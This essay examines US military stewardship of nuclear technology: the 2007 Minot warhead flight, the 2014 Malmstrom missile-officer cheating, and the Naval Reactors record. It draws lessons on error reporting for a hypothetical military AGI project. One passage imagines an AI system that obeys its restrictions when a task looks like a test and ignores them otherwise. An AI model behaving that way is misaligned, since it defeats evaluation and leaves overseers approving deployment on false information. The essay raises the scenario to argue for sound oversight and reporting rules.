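# Military stewardship of dangerous technology: nuclear weapons lapses, Naval Reactors and a military AGI project

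## What is being compared, and why

The US armed forces handle nuclear technology mainly as weapons, which the Air Force and the Navy keep ready for use, and as reactors, which power the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. Two organizations that do this work, the Air Force and Naval Reactors, have opposite reputations. In August 2007 an Air Force crew flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing they were on board, and in 2014 the Air Force discovered widespread cheating on tests among the officers who stand watch over its long-range missiles. Naval Reactors is the joint Navy and Department of Energy office responsible for every US naval reactor from design to disposal, and accident investigators have held it up as a model.

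Williams (2026), in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, counted more than 179 million miles steamed without a reactor accident or radioactive release that harmed people or the environment, and credited Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the program. Brandon Williams is hardly neutral, since he is a former submarine officer and heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that makes nuclear warheads and supports the naval program. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which was outside the program, reached much the same judgment in *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a NASA space shuttle. It reported that the program had by then accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

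The Air Force's nuclear weapons program and Naval Reactors belong to the same military. Both place young officers and enlisted people under the same system of rank and military law, and both put them in charge of equipment that leaves little room for carelessness. Military command and discipline alone therefore do not easily explain why Naval Reactors has been more careful than the Air Force. The reason for the difference bears on a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) under military command. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

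The contrast is also less sharp than the reputations suggest. An independent team that reviewed the nuclear forces for the Department of Defense (2014) judged that two cheating cases had "remarkably common characteristics." One case was among Air Force missile crews, and the other was at a Navy site in Charleston where sailors qualify to run reactors.

### Five terms

Nuclear surety is the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, so that nobody loses, damages or steals one, or uses one without authority. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in a Department of Defense handbook, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorizes it, and never at any other time or for any other reason. Engineers must design each weapon so that, before it receives its arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation is no more than one in a billion over its lifetime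 in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. Surety also depends on people. Under the two-person rule, for example, nobody may reach a weapon alone. At least two people must be present, and each must have passed a reliability screening, know the task and be able to spot an incorrect step.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) sets four standards. They call for measures to prevent a weapon from producing a nuclear yield in an accident, to prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a weapon without orders, to prevent inadvertent arming or launch, and to prevent unauthorized physical or digital access. The document defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance against it. It defines custody as responsibility for the control, transfer and movement of weapons and for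 access to them. By that definition, the 2007 flight was a failure of surety even though no weapon was damaged and no thief came near one, because the people who had custody of the warheads did not know they had it.

Safety culture means the shared habits that decide whether people notice, report and correct hazards when nobody makes them. Suppose a technician realizes after her shift that she tightened a bolt to the wrong setting, and nobody saw. Whether she tells her supervisor is a matter of safety culture. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, written for the civilian nuclear industry, defines it more formally as a collective commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals". It lists nine traits, among them a questioning attitude and the freedom to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The commission had issued a policy on retaliation in 1996,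 after workers at the Millstone power station suffered for whistleblowing. Millstone was a civilian plant, so retaliation against people who report problems is not confined to the military.

Error reporting means bringing mistakes, near misses and doubts to the attention of people who can act on them. Some of it is compulsory. When a nuclear unit fails a technical inspection, the Department of Defense requires the unit's service to notify a designated assistant secretary within 24 hours and to describe the deficiencies in detail. Such a rule covers only what inspectors find, so the technician's bolt stays secret unless she mentions it. Underreporting is the gap between the errors people know of and the errors they report.

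Technical authority is the power to set standards, grant exceptions and stop work, held by someone who is not responsible for schedule or mission output. If a submarine is due to sail on Monday with a pump slightly below specification, an officer who must get the ship to sea and can also waive the specification has a strong incentive to accept the pump. Technical authority gives the waiver decision to someone else. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this separation crucial and found it missing at NASA, where the shuttle's program manager had to balance cost, schedule and safety.

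Finally, a chain of command is the line of superiors and subordinates along which orders pass down and reports pass up. Only the President may order the use of US nuclear weapons, and that order goes through successive commanders to the crew that carries it out. When a part breaks or a crew is exhausted, someone at each level decides how much of the news to pass up. In 2014, reviewers writing for the Department of Defense worried that crews were meeting their targets "no matter what," and that leaders who saw only the results could lack an accurate picture of what it took to achieve them.

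### Who handles what

The Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) designs, builds and dismantles warheads and transports them to and from the military, which has custody for most of a weapon's life. Within the Air Force, bomber wings handle nuclear bombs and cruise missiles, and missile wings keep intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on alert. Missile officers stand watch in the launch control centers.

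Until 1992 a single headquarters, Strategic Air Command, ran both the bomber and the ICBM wings. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), a study of the systemic causes of the 2007 flight by a task force of the Pentagon's outside advisers, describes what happened next. The bombers went to Air Combat Command, until then mainly a fighter organization, and the ICBMs passed through the same command to Air Force Space Command. Neither command focused mainly on nuclear forces. The bombers and ICBMs were split this way at the time of the flight, but the Air Force has since formed Global Strike Command to run both.

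The Navy carries its nuclear weapons on 14 Ohio-class ballistic missile submarines, each able to carry 20 Trident II missiles. An office called Strategic Systems Programs, led by a rear admiral, looks after the weapon systems and their procedures. The Defense Science Board found that this office had hardly changed since the Cold War and recommended that the Air Force copy it.

Naval Reactors is responsible for propulsion plants, not weapons. It reports that it was operating 97 reactors at the end of 2024 and had accumulated over 7,600 reactor-years, each equal to one reactor operating for one year (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). Federal law makes it responsible for the research, design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance and disposal of these plants, and for selecting and training the people who run them. It also sets and enforces its own reactor safety standards, according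 to the Department of Energy's 2027 budget request. The fleet operates the ships day to day within limits set by Naval Reactors. A missile submarine therefore carries a reactor under Naval Reactors' rules and nuclear missiles under another organization's.

Air Force warheads and Navy reactors are an imperfect comparison because guarding a warhead and operating a reactor are different tasks. A reactor at sea runs for long stretches, and its operators watch temperatures and pressures that respond to what they do, so mistakes tend to show. A warhead in storage gives its handlers very little to watch, and on almost any day nothing would happen if they skipped a check. B-52 aircrews and weapons handlers told the Defense Science Board that nuclear work took between 5 and 20 percent of their time, and the board concluded that handling bomber weapons had come to feel like an exercise. Warhead guards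 must also protect against theft and deliberate misuse, which are a smaller part of a reactor operator's work.

The two reputations also rest on different standards. Naval Reactors is well regarded because no reactor accident has occurred. The Air Force lost its good reputation over the 2007 flight, a breach of procedure that injured nobody; the Defense Science Board described the harm as being to "confidence and careers." The flight would not count against the Air Force if the standard were injuries, and the Charleston cheating would count against the Navy if the standard were breaches of procedure.

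The Navy's own missile force is a closer match for the Air Force's nuclear force because it does the same job. The evidence on how the two compare is mixed. In 2008 the Defense Science Board saw little loss of nuclear focus in the Navy's operating forces or the Air Force's ICBM force. The decline it described at operating level was in the bombers. Six years later, a team reporting to the Department of Defense visited six Navy and seven Air Force nuclear sites and found a "surprisingly similar set of attitudes and issues" across submarines, bombers and missiles.

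### A military AGI project

A military AGI project is a state effort to build AGI in which military officers or defense officials decide what to train, which test results are good enough, and when to deploy the system. The project would still be military if most of the engineers were civilians and a private company owned the computers.

Those officials would rarely be the first to see something go wrong. Suppose an engineer reading logs notices that the system follows its restrictions when a task looks like a test and ignores them when it does not. She is unsure whether the problem is in the system or the test. A review is due next week, and her section chief has already told his superior that the system is ready. If she says nothing, or if the chief softens her report, the commander will approve the next step in good faith but on false information. A reactor has instruments that sound an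 alarm whether or not the crew wants to hear it, but with an AI system whose builders only partly understand its inner workings, the earliest warning could be one junior person's doubt. The safety of the project would then depend on whether that doubt reached someone with the power to halt the work.

Civilian organizations fail at this too. After foam struck the shuttle Columbia during its launch in 2003, a team of engineers tried to get pictures of the orbiter to assess the damage, but managers did not authorize any. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, program leaders had concluded that the strike was a maintenance problem long before anyone had analyzed it, and they spent at least as much time on whether people had followed proper channels as on why they wanted pictures. The shuttle broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died.

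### Three readings of the contrast

On this reading, military command makes safety worse because rank, fear for one's career and the demand for zero mistakes lead people to hide errors. Commanders then keep believing all is well until a failure is too large to hide.

Military discipline secures safety. Williams calls the naval record "a direct outgrowth of Rickover's perfectionism," and those who agree can say that the Air Force had its nuclear weapons lapses because it let its standards slip.

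How safely an organization handles dangerous technology depends on its design, whether it is military or civilian. After comparing NASA, which had failed, with a naval program that had not, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the people who own the technical requirements need as much say as the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and must be independent of them.

One can hold parts of more than one of these views, and official reviewers have differed. In 2008 the Defense Science Board wanted enough people in nuclear careers to sustain a "no defects" culture. In 2014 reviewers for the Department of Defense accepted the need for very high standards in the mission but argued that leaders who demanded perfection in every task, including paperwork, were making the mission riskier.

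One of the four questions still in dispute is whether rank suppresses the reporting of errors. This is hard to measure, because a unit that files few reports may be making few errors or may be leaving many unreported, and headquarters cannot tell which.

Another question is what the Naval Reactors record proves. The program compiles its own figures and enforces its own rules. Even if the record is as good as it appears, the engineering or the choice of recruits could explain it as much as anything military.

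Lessons from warheads and reactors may not carry over to AGI, because nuclear surety standards have had decades to settle and nobody building AGI could count on rules lasting that long. In *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the Department of Defense's announcement of the latest revision, the official Deborah Rosenblum said that the existing standards had not changed in substance since 1960.

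The last question is what reporting rules a military AGI project should have. The project could adapt some measures from the nuclear programs, such as the 24-hour deadline for reporting a failed inspection and the civilian regulator's opposition to retaliation. Someone would still have to decide which doubts an engineer must report and to whom, and whether the person who receives the report may halt the work without asking the commander first.

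## The 2007 Minot warhead transfer as a case against military custody

In 2007 the Air Force was retiring its Advanced Cruise Missiles. Technicians at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota removed the nuclear warheads, and B-52 bombers flew many of the missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. A B-52 holds twelve missiles on two racks called pylons, one under each wing. The Air Force called these flights "tactical ferry" and preferred them to trucks because moving the missiles by air would take 8 months instead of 24.

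Two investigations supply most of the public evidence on the flight of 30 August. Major General Douglas Raaberg, a senior officer in the command that owned the bombers, interviewed more than 70 witnesses within a month. *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads* (Raaberg, 2007) concentrated on who had done what at the two bases. The Defense Science Board's investigation, led by General Larry Welch, a retired Air Force chief of staff, looked for causes higher up.

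### How the warheads left Minot

The original plan was to fly pylons GZ203 and GZ377. In mid-August someone in the maintenance section replaced GZ203 with GZ358 because parts in GZ358's missiles would expire sooner. Technicians prepared GZ358 for the flight and left the six warheads in GZ203. The Defense Science Board found that the squadron had put the change in its movement plan but not in the internal documents that crews worked from each day.

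Raaberg traced the gap to slides that a very junior airman produced for the weekly scheduling meetings. Supervisors used the slides instead of the signed schedule, but the slides still listed GZ203. Supervisors rushed the last meeting before the flight because of a planned power outage, and one of them wrote down the old number and later copied it onto a whiteboard.

A cruise missile with a warhead looks the same from the outside as one without. To tell them apart, someone has to shine a flashlight through a small diamond-shaped window and read the label inside. On the morning of 29 August, the breakout crew, the team that opens the storage shelters, was required to do this for every missile in the shelter before any other work began. The crew opened the shelter holding pylon GZ203 at 8:49, and a driver towed the pylon out at 9:12. The team leader testified that he saw nobody using a flashlight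 on GZ203, asked whether it was "good to go," and accepted the answer that it was.

Three other groups should then have caught the mistake. The convoy crew had to check the payload before towing the missiles, the crew chief before accepting them at the aircraft, and the aircrew before flying. The convoy crew and the crew chief did not check it. The B-52's radar navigator checked only one missile, on the right-wing pylon, which technicians had prepared correctly. The loading team confirmed that every missile was set to "safe," but its manuals did not require it to check the payload. The controllers who approved the move had a database showing warheads in GZ203, but none of them consulted it.

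The bomber stood at Minot overnight, took off at 8:40 the next morning and landed at Barksdale at 11:23. It sat for about nine hours without a special guard, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Misplaced Nukes* (2017). That evening a Barksdale munitions team came to unload missiles they thought were harmless, but they still followed the procedure. One airman shone his flashlight through the window, saw a live warhead and called his supervisor. The five airmen present guarded the aircraft until security forces arrived.

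At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing recorded in *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the chairman, Senator Carl Levin, said that nobody had missed the warheads for over 36 hours. Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell, speaking for the Air Force, told him that the weapons had always been "in the hands of America's airmen." Under questioning, Darnell conceded that the pilots had not known what they were carrying and that Minot had not posted the extra guards that nuclear weapons require on a flight line.

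The danger of a nuclear explosion was remote. The crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, and never switched on power to them. But in an emergency the crew could have dropped the missiles or a whole pylon to lighten the aircraft, without knowing that the missiles contained plutonium. The Air Force told the senators that the warhead's insensitive explosive made a release of plutonium very unlikely, though it put the probability at "not zero." The greater risk was probably theft or tampering, since guards could not give the warheads the protection they needed without knowing they were there.

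### Procedural drift

Many of the shortcuts taken on 29 August were already habits. The Defense Science Board found several examples in the bomber force of procedural drift, in which quicker, unapproved local practices gradually replace written procedure.

The breakout crew's check of a shelter should take about 45 minutes, and everyone else should wait until it is finished. To save time, breakout and convoy crews had started working at the same time, and drivers hitched up a trailer while the check was still under way. On 29 August the pylon was out of the shelter in roughly half the time the check alone should have taken.

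Crews had also come to use fewer markings. They had once put placards on several sides of a pylon without warheads and orange cones around it. The board found that by 2007 Minot used only one sheet of paper, placed somewhere on the pylon. Raaberg described two sheets, one on each side, and found that their number and position varied. On the morning of the move, GZ377 had its sheets and GZ203 had none, but nobody on the team reacted, which Raaberg called "simply baffling." One explanation is that people who often see a marking missing or out of place stop treating its absence as a warning.

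Crews had also once compared serial numbers and signed a form whenever a bomber weapon passed between groups. The Air Force had dropped this practice for bomber weapons but kept it for ICBM warheads. The Defense Science Board was told that this was because ICBM warheads routinely leave the base for missile sites, while bomber weapons move only on base, for exercises. That reasoning did not fit a program for flying cruise missiles between states. Signed custody would probably have exposed the error, because the serial numbers on GZ203 belonged to missiles with warheads.

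The remaining checks had become much less thorough. Crews' checklists included an instruction to "verify" the payload, but some crew members did not think this meant they had to look. The radar navigator said he had learned in training to check only a sample, and others in his squadron said spot checks were customary there. Raaberg found that instructors at the B-52 school expected crews to learn nuclear work after graduating, while the squadrons assumed the school had already taught crews to inspect missiles.

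Drift of this kind makes a series of checks much weaker than it looks. If each of four checks misses an armed missile one time in a hundred, and the misses are independent, all four fail together only once in a hundred million times. The misses at Minot were not independent, because everyone believed that the load was inert and that someone else had checked. Raaberg summarized the scheduling failure as "too much trust and no verification," and the description also fits the flight line.

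Some weaknesses were in the rules themselves rather than the result of drift. Air Force rules allowed bases to keep armed and unarmed missiles in the same shelter, as Strategic Air Command had done during the Cold War. The rules required crews to mark the unarmed missiles but were vague about how, and the Defense Science Board found no written directive that specified the markings.

### Attention higher up

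The board's larger finding was that senior people had stopped paying attention. It compared the most senior people whose main daily work was nuclear in 1990 and 2007. On both the Joint Staff and the Air Force's headquarters staff, that person was a two-star general in 1990 and a colonel in 2007. At US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear operations, nuclear work was spread across 24 offices, and the highest-ranking officer who did it every day was one grade below colonel. No headquarters between the bomber wings and the top concentrated on the nuclear mission.

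Bomber crews spent most of their time on conventional missions, and their training reflected this. The course for new B-52 crews had no nuclear training flights, only one simulator session, and its instructors were not qualified for nuclear missions. One experienced aircraft commander told the Defense Science Board, "The nuclear mission is all about procedures; the conventional mission is about operational results." An officer who thinks this way has little reason to expect that following procedures will advance his career, though he will not necessarily be careless.

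Inspections should have revealed the decline. Minot's bomb wing had failed a nuclear surety inspection in 2003, but it had passed six since 1996 and done well in all four of its nuclear readiness tests. The Defense Science Board thought the readiness tests were too easy, because a wing sometimes had to prepare only one aircraft. According to the Air Force's own review, which the Senate Armed Services Committee received in 2008, inspectors scheduled surety inspections as much as 18 months in advance, so commanders could pick their best people and equipment.

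On 25 June 2007, a two-person handling crew at Minot failed a surprise evaluation of how it opened a shelter and checked the missiles. The sergeant on that crew held the same role on 29 August. Raaberg called this "the only sliver of a trend" in the inspection records. It is hardly conclusive, but it suggests that surprise evaluations of ordinary work were more likely to catch the problem than the scheduled inspections.

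The Department of Defense's own advisers had also warned it. In 1995 a committee on nuclear weapons surety reported that the bomber units were still proud and competent, but would soon lose their experience unless commanders deliberately renewed it. It predicted that if the bombers' parent command gave less attention to nuclear work, the attitudes of unit commanders and aircrews would change as experienced people left. In 1998 a Defense Science Board panel reported that the same command had suspended nuclear readiness inspections for three years, and that people in both the Air Force and the Navy doubted whether a nuclear career was still promising. Another panel wrote in 2006 that senior attention to managing nuclear weapons had been "minimal at best" since the Cold War.

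Senior leaders seemed to welcome each of these reports, according to the board, but very few of the recommendations had a lasting effect. Welch told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the department did correct deficiencies when his task force pointed them out. Attention then faded, and new deficiencies appeared.

### The Taiwan shipment and the dismissals

The military had also sent ICBM components to Taiwan by mistake in 2006, according to the *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons* (2008). The components were reentry vehicle assemblies, which belong to the part of a missile that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. Defense Secretary Robert Gates assigned the investigation to Admiral Kirkland Donald, then the head of Naval Reactors.

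Air & Space Forces Magazine blames the shipment largely on the Defense Logistics Agency, which stores and distributes supplies for all the services. The Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, led by former defense secretary James Schlesinger, blamed both incidents on inattention by Air Force leaders. Both judgments could be right, since the agency could have sent the wrong parts while the Air Force neglected to keep track of them. The task force endorsed an Air Force decision to take distribution back from the agency and keep control of each item throughout its life.

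The Air Force first treated the flight as a local failure. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007), Major General Richard Newton repeatedly called it "an isolated incident" involving a limited number of airmen, but he also admitted an "erosion" of standards at both bases. A reporter pointed out that an erosion sounds gradual. Newton announced that the Air Force had relieved three colonels of command: the wing commander and the maintenance group commander at Minot, and the operations group commander at Barksdale. It had already removed the commander of the Minot munitions squadron.

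At a hearing in February 2008, the Senate Armed Services Committee heard that the Air Force had removed seven leaders and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties. Raaberg estimated that about 25 people had failed to do something they were required to do, and Darnell said that 13 had faced action under military law. In June, Gates cited the flight and the Taiwan shipment when he asked for the resignations of Secretary Michael Wynne, the Air Force's civilian head, and General T. Michael Moseley, its chief of staff. It was the first time both leaders of a service had been forced out at once.

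### The case against the military as custodian

Critics of military custody can cite the Minot transfer as strong evidence. A military organization is supposed to add rank, checklists and the threat of punishment to the handling of dangerous things, and Minot had all three. Yet nobody there shone a flashlight through the windows of the missiles on GZ203. The task was easy and routine, done at a home base without the pressure of war, by people who had the right instructions.

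Armed forces also have wars to fight. After 1991 the Air Force was in combat almost continuously, and bombers that could drop conventional weapons were in demand. The Defense Science Board accepted that most of the changes that had pushed nuclear work aside were made for good reasons, but thought their combined effect was harmful. This strengthens the case against military custody, because it does not depend on anyone having acted foolishly. If sensible commanders keep moving people and attention to the most urgent mission, they will keep neglecting weapons in storage.

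Responsibility for the warheads also lay at a surprisingly low level. The officer who kept the records of Minot's warheads told Raaberg that he alone, and not any commander, was responsible for them. Raaberg recommended that the squadron and wing commanders formally accept custody of their own weapons, and noted that the Air Force had never required this.

Still, most of this evidence is about the bomber force rather than the military as a whole. The team that found the warheads was also military. Raaberg told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had not seen the same erosion in the Air Force's ICBM wing at the same base. The Navy's Strategic Systems Programs had kept its organization and its single purpose since 1957. Welch observed that careful habits had lasted best in forces with one mission. The Minot transfer is therefore better evidence against giving dangerous technology to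 a unit with a more pressing job than against giving it to the military at all.

The critic can fairly reply that an organization keeps a single mission only as long as senior commanders protect it. Those commanders had broken up Strategic Air Command, and the most senior nuclear post on the Navy's headquarters staff had also fallen in rank. But the critic's case depends on a comparison with civilian custodians, and the Minot flight doesn't show whether they would have done better under budget cuts and competing demands.

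### What the crews knew

The evidence mostly points to inattention, rather than fear of reporting bad news, as the cause of the flight. Neither the crews who moved and loaded GZ203 nor the aircrew that flew it knew that it held warheads, so they had no error to conceal. Making it safer to report mistakes would not have helped a driver who thought he was towing inert missiles. A radiation detector might have, and Raaberg recommended using one to check every missile as it left the storage area.

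One person objected, the supervisor of the maintenance bay where technicians prepared missiles for the ferry flights. While the crews were at the shelters on 29 August, the assistant head of the handling section telephoned her, and she told him that GZ203 had never been through her shop and was not ready. He promised to get back to her and looked at a schedule, which did not list GZ203. He then called a member of the team at the shelter, who told him he had the wrong schedule and that the number was on the whiteboard. After finding GZ203 on another schedule and on the whiteboard, he let the move continue. She testified that he never called her back. Raaberg was sure she would have stopped the operation if he had.

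Levin told the hearing that a deputy maintenance chief, apparently the same man, had noticed the discrepancy and never reported it to his supervisor. Raaberg's account suggests that he was mistaken rather than afraid to speak up. He looked into the discrepancy but trusted a number on a whiteboard over the person whose shop did the work.

There are some signs that airmen did not feel free to speak up. Members of the handling section described a supervisor who routinely scolded them and whom they felt unable to ask for help. Raaberg did not connect this with any of the missed checks, but he may not have been able to, because several of the people closest to those checks used their right to silence and others testified while their careers were at risk. At the Department of Defense briefing, reporters repeatedly asked Newton what the airmen had told investigators when asked why they skipped the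 procedures. He kept answering that they had lacked attention to detail, which describes the failure but does not explain it.

Some people had taken concerns to their superiors before the flight. The outgoing production superintendent, who oversaw the squadron's maintenance work, had warned that his replacement was not up to the job, but nobody found a better one. Another member of the squadron tried to remove several weak supervisors, but senior enlisted men blocked most of the changes. These concerns, like the bay supervisor's objection, reached someone who could have acted on them. The bay supervisor needed a rule that the missiles stay where they were until someone had answered her. Protection from retaliation would have done little for her, since she had already spoken.

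## The 2014 missile officer cheating and the demand for zero mistakes

The dozens of missile officers who cheated on tests at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana knew they were breaking the rules, unlike the crews at Minot in 2007. The cheating went on for two years before the Air Force discovered it by accident.

Malmstrom is home to one of the Air Force's three missile wings, each of which then had 150 Minuteman III missiles. Most missile officers are between 22 and 27 years old. They stand watch in crews, under a commander and a deputy, in underground launch control centers that can be a three-hour drive from the base. Most stood watch about eight times a month.

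### The monthly tests

Each officer took three written tests a month, with about 30 questions each, and completed a simulator session. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James and Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, the head of Global Strike Command, described the system in the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014). The passing score was 90 percent, but officers felt pressure to score 100 percent every time. James said that in some cases scores alone had decided who got promoted.

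Scores mattered so much partly because commanders had little else to judge officers by. Fujii-Takamoto (2016) explained in *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* that nothing visible happens when a watch goes well. Commanders could therefore tell officers apart only by their mistakes, and any score below 100 counted as one. An officer who missed a single question passed easily but ranked behind every colleague who missed none. Those who did well could become instructors, who stood two watches a month instead of eight.

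Four junior officers, whom investigators called "the librarians," were at the center of the cheating (Burns, 2014, *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring*). They shared answers by text message and photograph, including a photograph of a classified answer. The tests covered emergency war orders, the messages that crews receive about targeting and launching missiles. Wilson said that all the cheaters could have passed on their own but wanted perfect scores. That is plausible, but their results don't show what they would have scored without help.

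Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* groups the 79 officers whom the main investigation found at fault by what they had done. Twenty-eight had both sent and received answers, 30 had received test information, nine had asked for answers and got them, and four had sent them. Three had asked for answers but got none, and only five had known about the cheating without taking part.

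James told reporters that "if one person had spoken up, this could have been very different." The breakdown of the 79 officers' involvement helps explain why nobody did. Seventy-four could not have reported the cheating without admitting their own part in it or inviting questions about it, and the other five would have had to turn in colleagues.

The Air Force discovered the cheating through a drug investigation. Its criminal investigators were looking into two officers at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and text messages on their phones led to officers at several other bases, including Malmstrom. Investigators then found test material on the Malmstrom officers' phones. Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* reported the official view that the cheating might never have been discovered without the drug case.

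At first the Air Force thought the cheating had taken place in August and September 2013, but the phones showed that it might have started as early as November 2011 and continued until November 2013. It may have gone on even longer, because answers passed on by word of mouth would have left no trace on a phone.

### The Holmes investigation

On 27 January 2014, Wilson asked Lieutenant General Mike Holmes, the deputy head of the Air Force's training command, to investigate. Holmes had a month to examine the conduct of the Malmstrom officers, as well as testing, training and leadership across the missile force. Published figures differ because the number of suspects kept changing. The Air Force first announced 34 (Garamone, *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*).

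| Officers | What the number covers |
|---|---|
| 92 | Suspects later in January 2014 |
| 98 | Suspects when criminal investigators passed cases to Holmes |
| 88 | Cases Holmes reviewed; criminal investigators kept the other ten |
| 79 | Officers Holmes found at fault, after clearing nine |
| 100 | Suspects by 27 March 2014, including the nine Holmes cleared |
| 82 | Officers facing discipline from their commanders by then, leaving out the nine cleared and nine still with criminal investigators |

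Wilson estimated that Malmstrom had roughly 200 missile officers, so about half of them had come under suspicion.

Holmes found fear of failure throughout the missile force. Senior leaders had repeatedly called perfection the standard, and officers believed any error would draw high-level attention and could end their careers. They had come to see pointing out their own mistakes as "counterproductive." Even simulator practice worked like a test, because a mistake could disqualify an officer from standing watch. Officers therefore had good reason to hide their weaknesses instead of practicing to correct them.

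Leaders also sent mixed messages. They pressed for high scores, which they thought would show inspectors that their units were ready, but tolerated crew commanders and test supervisors who helped junior officers. Senior leaders took each test as a group before the crews did, to check that it was fair, and the crews suspected these leaders of helping each other. Some instructors at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where missile officers train, had led students to expect help on the tests. Crew members were supposed to work as a team on watch, so a crew commander could easily think of giving his deputy an answer as taking care of him.

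Holmes concluded that no commander had taken part in the cheating or known about the specific forms it took. But 60.2 percent of the missile officers he surveyed agreed to some extent that their squadron leaders knew of improper behavior, and another 10.4 percent declined to answer, according to the Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. One officer told investigators that "leadership pretends that cheating is not happening." Both findings could be true, since a squadron commander might have known that people helped each other on tests without knowing that four lieutenants or captains were texting answers to dozens of others.

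Wilson gave a narrower explanation at the briefing, saying the cheating would probably never have happened if the four officers at the center of it had not been at Malmstrom. That may be true of the text messages, but it does not explain why so many others joined in. Three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, and Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, told the Associated Press that they had "more likely adopted the standards they found" when they arrived.

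Holmes found no cheating at the other two missile bases, but this is weak evidence that there was none. He visited both bases and questioned groups of officers, and Wilson asked every missile crew member whether they knew of any misuse of test material. The evidence at Malmstrom had come from phones, but investigators did not search phones at the other bases, and Wilson told reporters that they had no lead to justify it. Investigators relied on officers to confess in a force where admitting a much smaller error could damage a career.

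The surveys did show that Malmstrom's officers had less confidence in the integrity of testing than officers at the other bases. But as Fujii-Takamoto pointed out, they answered after the scandal became public, and may have been more willing than the others to admit problems.

On 27 March 2014, the Air Force removed nearly all the commanders in charge of Malmstrom's missile crews. The wing commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, resigned, and nine officers below him lost their posts for failing to supervise the crews properly. They received letters of admonishment or reprimand and could stay in the Air Force. Holmes had also found fault higher in the chain of command, but the Air Force punished no generals or anyone else outside the wing for it.

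Most of the officers who cheated received administrative penalties. Lowther (2015), in *A year later*, counted 16 who received a more serious punishment that included a reprimand and loss of pay. Four cases were still open. Adam Lowther had been one of Holmes's investigators, so he knew the cases well but was not an independent judge of how the Air Force handled them.

A reporter asked Wilson whether he was punishing the commanders for missing the cheating or for the micromanagement that Holmes had criticized. Wilson replied that commanders should know what their crews are doing without directing everything they do. The distinction is reasonable, but nine officers had just lost their posts over misconduct that nobody had reported to them, and other commanders could easily have concluded that they should watch their own crews more closely to avoid the same fate.

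### How inspections displaced the mission

The pressure on the missile crews came partly from the Air Force's response to the 2007 warhead flight. The Defense Science Board task force under General Larry Welch had asked for a "no defects" culture. The Air Force then made its nuclear inspections more demanding. Before Global Strike Command took over the missile wings in 2009, about 90 inspectors arrived at Malmstrom with instructions to "look deeper, look harder, and look longer," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The wing had to repeat part of the inspection within 90 days because of the deficiencies they found.

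The Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Science Board* summarizes a later report in which Welch's advisers warned that too many inspections and exercises lead to an "unrealistic zero-risk mindset." Satisfying the inspectors could then compete with being ready for the mission.

The Defense Science Board's *Final Report of the Permanent Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Surety* (2013) repeated the warning. Inspectors at one base had recorded a major finding because some stickers on personnel records measured 1.5 inches instead of 2. Sixty inspectors had recently visited a unit of 135 people, and in one crowded workspace they outnumbered the people doing the work by three to one. Sergeants and officers were supervising jobs well below their rank because they thought their units could not risk a mistake during an inspection.

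But the same report called the nuclear forces "thoroughly professional." The board gathered its information between August and December 2012, when the cheating at Malmstrom was probably already under way. The Air Force's chief of staff found the report reassuring, although he already knew of bad behavioral trends in the missile force, according to PBS. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Investigator praised Air Force’s nuclear unit* noted that, in the month the report came out, an officer wrote that the missile unit at Minot was suffering from "rot." The board recognized the pressure that later helped explain the cheating, but it did not find the cheating. It relied mainly on visiting units and talking to people, which is a much better way to learn about complaints than about misconduct people are hiding.

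In 2014, after learning of the cheating at Malmstrom and a separate case in the Navy, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces. Assistant Secretary of Defense Madelyn Creedon and Rear Admiral Peter Fanta led the internal one, which covered personnel, training, testing, command oversight and investment. Welch and retired Admiral John Harvey led the independent one. They spent 90 days on it and spoke to people at every level.

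Welch and Harvey described how a sensible concern for accuracy had turned into "micro-perfection," which they said "generates macro-risk to the mission." When a unit failed an inspection or someone made an embarrassing mistake, headquarters often added a procedure to prevent a repeat. Different offices kept adding instructions until wing commanders could not follow them all. A senior sergeant said that people spent "more time proving we are doing our job right" than doing it. Supervisors watched their people more closely, work slowed, and crews had less time to train for the mission.

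They found that inspections had begun to replace the work they were supposed to check. In 2013, the missile wing at Minot spent more than 100 days on 32 inspections and similar exercises. It also received 59 other visits, including some from congressional delegations. A whole wing could fail an inspection because of one airman's mistake and one inspector's judgment, even if the mistake was not critical. After a failure, the unit faced more scrutiny, which left its people less time to improve.

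Commanders kept some of the burden in place themselves. The Department of Defense had relaxed its rules on the records that show whether people are reliable enough for nuclear work, but the reviewers found no commander who had stopped the extra checks. Most commanders admitted they kept the checks to protect themselves from inspectors' criticism.

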